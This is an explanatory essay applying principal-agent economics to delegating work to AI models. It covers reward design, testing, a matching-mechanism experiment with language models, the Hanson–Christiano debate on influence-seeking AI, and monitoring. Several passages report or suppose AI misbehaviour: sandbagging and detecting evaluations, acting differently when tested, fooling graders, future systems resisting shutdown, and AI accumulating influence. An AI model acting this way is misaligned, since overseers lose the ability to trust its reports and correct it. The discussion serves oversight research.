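Enforcement has the same weakness as payment, since fines, prison and disgrace deter only agents that care about them. The principal can still stop using a model, but Kolt warns that this may be expensive when important work depends on the model, and that some future systems might resist. Penalizing the provider can also change what a model does, even if the model is indifferent to penalties, because the provider can lose money in court and lose customers. Kolt cites an argument that producers of AI systems may care a lot about their reputations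 and could train their models accordingly.

Some remedies don't rely on pay or punishment. A developer can give the analysis to one copy of a model and the writing to another, and score each copy on its own part. The developer can also remove options, as Sun and colleagues did when they blocked a model's attempts to look up answers online. But schemes that reward clerks with time off have no obvious use with an agent that doesn't get tired.

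### Random weights when only the average counts

When a coin toss decided between two pay rules, the analyst did some writing to insure himself against an unlucky toss. An AI system trained to maximise its average reward gains nothing from such insurance. The following example is an inference from Ederer and colleagues' model, not an experimental result.

Suppose a developer trains a model to write market studies and allows 10,000 tokens for each. Every 1,000 tokens used for analysis add 6 points to the analysis score, and every 1,000 used for writing add 4 points to the writing score. After each study, a coin toss decides which score becomes the reward.

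| Tokens for analysis and writing | Analysis score | Writing score | Average reward with the coin toss | Reward if the lower score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 36 | 16 | 26 | 16 |
| 4,000 and 6,000 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |

With the coin toss, the model earns the most on average by doing no writing. It gets nothing for half of its studies, but over 1,000 studies it collects about 30,000 points, give or take 950, compared with 24,000 for balanced work. It would make the same choice if each score had a published weight of one half. The same applies to a provider with many separate contracts.

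A person whose satisfaction rose with the square root of the reward would choose the middle row. The developer could imitate this by making the reward the square root of whichever score the coin picks. But then the coin would be unnecessary, because averaging the two square roots would give the model the same incentive. The only benefit of the toss would be that just one half needs marking.

If the model's reward is the lower of its analysis and writing scores, balanced work earns the highest reward, even if the model isn't averse to risk. The rule still depends on good grading, as it did with a human analyst. If the model finds a way to fool the writing grader completely, it can go back to doing only analysis.

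The rule may also slow learning at first. If every early attempt scores zero for writing, they all earn zero reward, and training has no better attempts to reinforce. The developer could start by rewarding both scores and later reward only the lower one.

The example also assumes that each extra token of analysis is as useful as the last. If the gains shrink as the analysis gets longer, even a model that maximises its average reward will do some writing. But it will do the same amount under published equal weights, so uncertainty about the weights still has no effect.

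### Testing a model instead of screening it

A principal can offer an agent a menu of contracts and learn the agent's cost from the one it chooses, but must pay the agent an information rent. If the agent is an AI model, the principal may be able to measure the cost instead, by running many identical copies on the same task.

The earlier examples suggest how much this could be worth, though that is again an inference from the models. Suppose the retailer wants to know whether a provider is running its large model, which resolves 60% of hard enquiries, or its small one, which resolves 10%. The retailer sends 20 old enquiries whose correct answers it knows, and concludes that the large model is running if at least 7 replies are right. Whichever model is running, the test gives the wrong answer less than 1% of the time. If the provider charges 15 cents per 1,000 tokens, the test costs $9.

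In the two-type menu example, a perfect test was worth 300 to the principal and an 80% accurate test was worth 145. By the same calculation, a 99% accurate test is worth about 292. Repetition can therefore make a menu almost unnecessary if the test is cheap and measures the right thing.

The retailer's test shows how often the service succeeds but not what the provider pays for computing, so no number of test questions will expose a provider that overstates its costs to get a higher fee. A developer that runs its own model also knows its computing costs, so it learns much more from repeated testing than a customer does.

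Even the developer may not know how hard the next task will be. A success rate of 60% could mean that the model has a 60% chance on every task, or that it always solves six tasks in ten and never solves the other four. Running each old task ten times would distinguish these cases. But if the model always fails some tasks, a provider that can recognise them in advance still has private information.

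The principal could try the new task itself several times, but by then it would already have paid for the work. Some tasks also don't allow a trial run. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind framework for delegating work to and between AI agents, gives financial trades and sent emails as examples of actions that can't be undone. A developer can simulate these, but the results are only useful if the model behaves the same way in simulation as in real use.

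Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which leading models deliberately underperformed on tests or detected that they were being evaluated. These experiments were run in controlled settings, so they don't measure how often models do this in ordinary work.

Repeating a test reduces random error but can't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model does the more demanding half of a job 95% of the time when it recognises a test, and 40% of the time otherwise. If it recognises eight tests in ten, the measured rate will be 84%. Running the test ten thousand times would make the developer more confident in that figure, even though the rate in real work is 40%.

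A better check is for the developer to choose a random sample of the model's work after it is finished, inspect it, and compare it with the test results. Customers have a similar problem if a provider sends anything that looks like a test to its best model, so they should mix test questions with ordinary requests.

### How language models respond to matching rules

A principal that can't measure an agent's costs or preferences can still ask about them under rules that make truthful answers the agent's best choice. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) tested whether language models respond to such rules as theory predicts in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* They studied matching, in which a central procedure assigns applicants to places without using money.

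Each market had five applicants and five places. A language model, either OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted for each applicant. The prompt gave the model the applicant's true preferences, and the model could submit those or a different ranking. Every applicant knew all the others' preferences, which made strategic lying as easy as possible. Hoshino and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and ran 100 trials for each combination of rule, model and preferences, in three settings: jobs, high schools and nurseries.

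Under deferred acceptance, applicants apply to their favourite place first. Each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the others, who apply to the next place on their lists. Acceptances become final only when the applications stop, so an applicant loses nothing by trying for its favourite. Under the Boston rule, each acceptance is final immediately. An applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already taken, so it can do better by listing a safer place first.

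In random serial dictatorship, applicants choose in a random order. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance starts with the ordinary procedure, then removes some claims that stop other applicants from getting places they prefer. This can help applicants as a group, but occasionally one of them can gain by lying.

| Rule | Is honesty always a best policy? | Truthful reports by models | Truthful reports by people in earlier experiments |
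|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

The first two rows compare models and people facing the same preferences and similar instructions. The last row is a looser comparison because the instructions differed. People were more honest under the adjusted rule, although it sometimes rewards lying, while the models were more honest under ordinary deferred acceptance, as theory predicts. The models also lied less than people under the adjusted rule, although Hoshino and colleagues had expected them to lie more.

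The models often misreported under the Boston rule, and misreporting often got them a better place. Under the adjusted rule, it often backfired. The models may have misunderstood the procedure or tried to be too clever, but the experiment can't show which.

Another rule, top trading cycles, lets applicants trade the places where they have priority. Applicants can never gain by lying under this rule, yet Gemini reported truthfully only about 70% to 90% of the time, less than under the adjusted rule. GPT-5.2 was truthful more often under top trading cycles than under the adjusted rule. It also lied more under several rules when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, though the rules were the same. A principal therefore can't assume that a rule will still work after a change of model or instructions.

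Some models named a mechanism or its best strategy without any hint in the prompt, so some of the honesty may come from remembering textbooks rather than working out the incentives. A test with an unfamiliar rule would help to separate the two. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers could take advantage of these unprompted associations by publishing clear explanations of their rules for models to learn from.

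The models in this experiment had no costs of their own to hide, since the prompt assigned their preferences. The results therefore apply more to models that represent people than to models choosing their own work. If workers sent models to bid for shifts, an employer could expect more honest answers under a simple rule like random serial dictatorship. But the models would probably also exploit the loopholes in a rule like the Boston rule, which people often struggle to do well.

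### Do economic models show that the losses will be modest?

The economist Robin Hanson used research on principals and agents to challenge a prediction by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had described a future in which AI systems increasingly pursue imperfect substitutes for human goals, and some of them seek influence. Hanson took this to mean that more capable agents would collect such large rents that people would end up worse off. Rents in economic models are typically modest, and Hanson argued that anyone who expects AI to be radically different must explain why.

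Christiano replied that his scenario requires only ordinary rents, which AI systems could use to gain influence. The main loss would come later, outside the original working relationship. People could become richer while losing much of their share of influence over the future. In a worse version, influence-seeking systems could come into violent conflict with people.

Small rents can add up. If an agent produces work worth 100 a year, and each year keeps 5 and invests it at 5%, it has about 1,050 after 50 years, or more than ten years' worth of its output. But an AI system can build up savings this way only if it keeps what it earns. It can't do so if the gains go to the company that owns it, or if it is switched off after each job.

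Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined the dispute in 2020 and concluded that existing research couldn't settle it. The research is consistent with AI agents earning some rents, but it doesn't predict how large those rents would be or what the agents would do with them. Carlier and Davidson also found that small changes in the models' assumptions can lead to very different results. The result of the flat-fee example likewise depends heavily on how steeply value rises with cost.

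Carlier and Davidson also found that the models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal. They searched extensively and spoke with several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that someone can enforce the contract and that the principal knows everything the agent could do.

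Hanson objected that critics can accuse any economic theory of resting on unrealistic assumptions. He added that people in ordinary working relationships also overlook things their agents might do, so economists would have reason to model such oversights if they mattered a great deal. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted saw little to learn from such models, because the results follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson answered that simple models, such as supply and demand, can still be useful.

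However, the claim that losses are modest depends heavily on the assumption that principals know their agents' options. In the flat-fee example, the principal loses much of the possible gain but never ends up worse off than if it hadn't delegated, because it can always offer nothing. A principal that overlooks a dangerous option doesn't have this protection. If it expects to gain 5 from a job but misses a 1% chance that the agent will cause damage of 1,000, it will accept a job that loses it 5 on average. Economic models that assume away such cases don't show how common they are.

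Carlier and Davidson consider wages a smaller problem. They suggest replacing the wage in the economic models with something an AI agent might value, such as computing power, which would leave the mathematics much the same. But an AI agent may not respond to such an offer. The AI models in Su's experiment showed no clear response to a promised bonus.

Other research covers principals who can't pay the agent and can only limit its choices, like the water company that forbids relabelling. Carlier and Davidson compare this with confining an AI system so that it can take only approved actions. They doubt this research will help, because it assumes the limits hold, while the practical question with a very capable system is whether they will.

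In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when it makes sense to delegate to an agent whose aims may differ from the principal's. They point out that well-known earlier models assume the principal knows how the agent's aims differ, which is unrealistic for AI. In their model, the principal is uncertain about the agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs and what it can do.

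There is a proof that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's preferences match the principal's almost perfectly, after the principal has taken the agent's knowledge into account. A narrower range of decisions can be worth delegating to a less well-aligned agent that is better informed or more capable. People already do this when they hire a financial adviser whose fees they would rather not pay.

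The same distinction applies to an agent that prefers tasks requiring little effort, since this preference suits only some lists of tasks. A principal that doesn't know the agent's preferences exactly may still know enough about the list to judge whether they suit it.

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both sides have consistent beliefs and aims, which they concede is rarely true, especially of AI systems. They also note that a more capable agent can face different decisions from those the principal faces, including some with higher stakes. A good record on small jobs is therefore not enough to justify giving the agent much larger ones.

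### Monitoring and responsibility

AI agents are harder to monitor than people in some ways and easier in others. Kolt points out that they may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. Other AI systems could do the checking, but they may have the same faults. But AI agents can keep detailed records automatically, and their developers can read the reasoning they write down. Researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people. In one, they built deceptive agents to test whether safeguards worked.

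A customer usually gets less information than the developer. Tomašev and colleagues recommend following the work as it happens, rather than checking only the result, when a task is long or critical or when the method matters as much as the result. But a provider may be unable to reveal its methods without exposing private data or trade secrets. In some cases, the provider could use cryptographic proofs to show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data.

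Monitoring becomes harder when one agent passes work to another. If a customer hires agent A, which hires agent B, the customer may have no contract with B and no way to inspect its work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that A monitor B and send the customer a signed report. The customer then only needs to check that A monitors well, perhaps with the help of an independent certifier.

But monitoring is also work, and some parts of it take more effort than others. Agent A might confirm that B finished on time, which is easy, and skip checking whether B's conclusions were right. A's signature on the report would prove who wrote it but not how carefully A checked. The customer can reduce this risk by occasionally inspecting B's work directly, if the contract with A allows it.

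Tomašev and colleagues also propose delegating a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. If a task is too vague or expensive to verify, the principal should keep dividing it until each part can be checked. This would help with the market study if the principal could test the calculations and the writing separately. It would help less with the creative thinking that the school couldn't measure. Under a strict version of the rule, such work would stay with the principal and might not get done.

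An agent's record can also be misleading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. Suppose two equally capable agents succeed at 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones. One takes only easy tasks and succeeds 98% of the time. The other accepts every task, 30% of which are hard, and succeeds about 87% of the time. A principal who sees only the overall success rates will choose the agent that avoids hard tasks.

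The proposed remedy is to replace the single score with separate credentials for particular skills. This is similar to risk adjustment for surgeons and has the same weakness, since agents can still pick the easiest cases within each category. With AI models, a principal can also give every candidate the same set of tasks and count any refusal as a failure, so none can improve its score by choosing easier work. The results will still be misleading if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use.

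Someone must also bear the cost when an agent fails. Tomašev and colleagues describe one arrangement in which an agent that abandons a job pays any extra cost of hiring a replacement. If the original price was 50 and the replacement costs 65, the agent owes 15. This works only if the agent has money or a provider is responsible for its debts. Otherwise, the principal can limit what the agent can do, for example by capping the value of its transactions until it has a better record.
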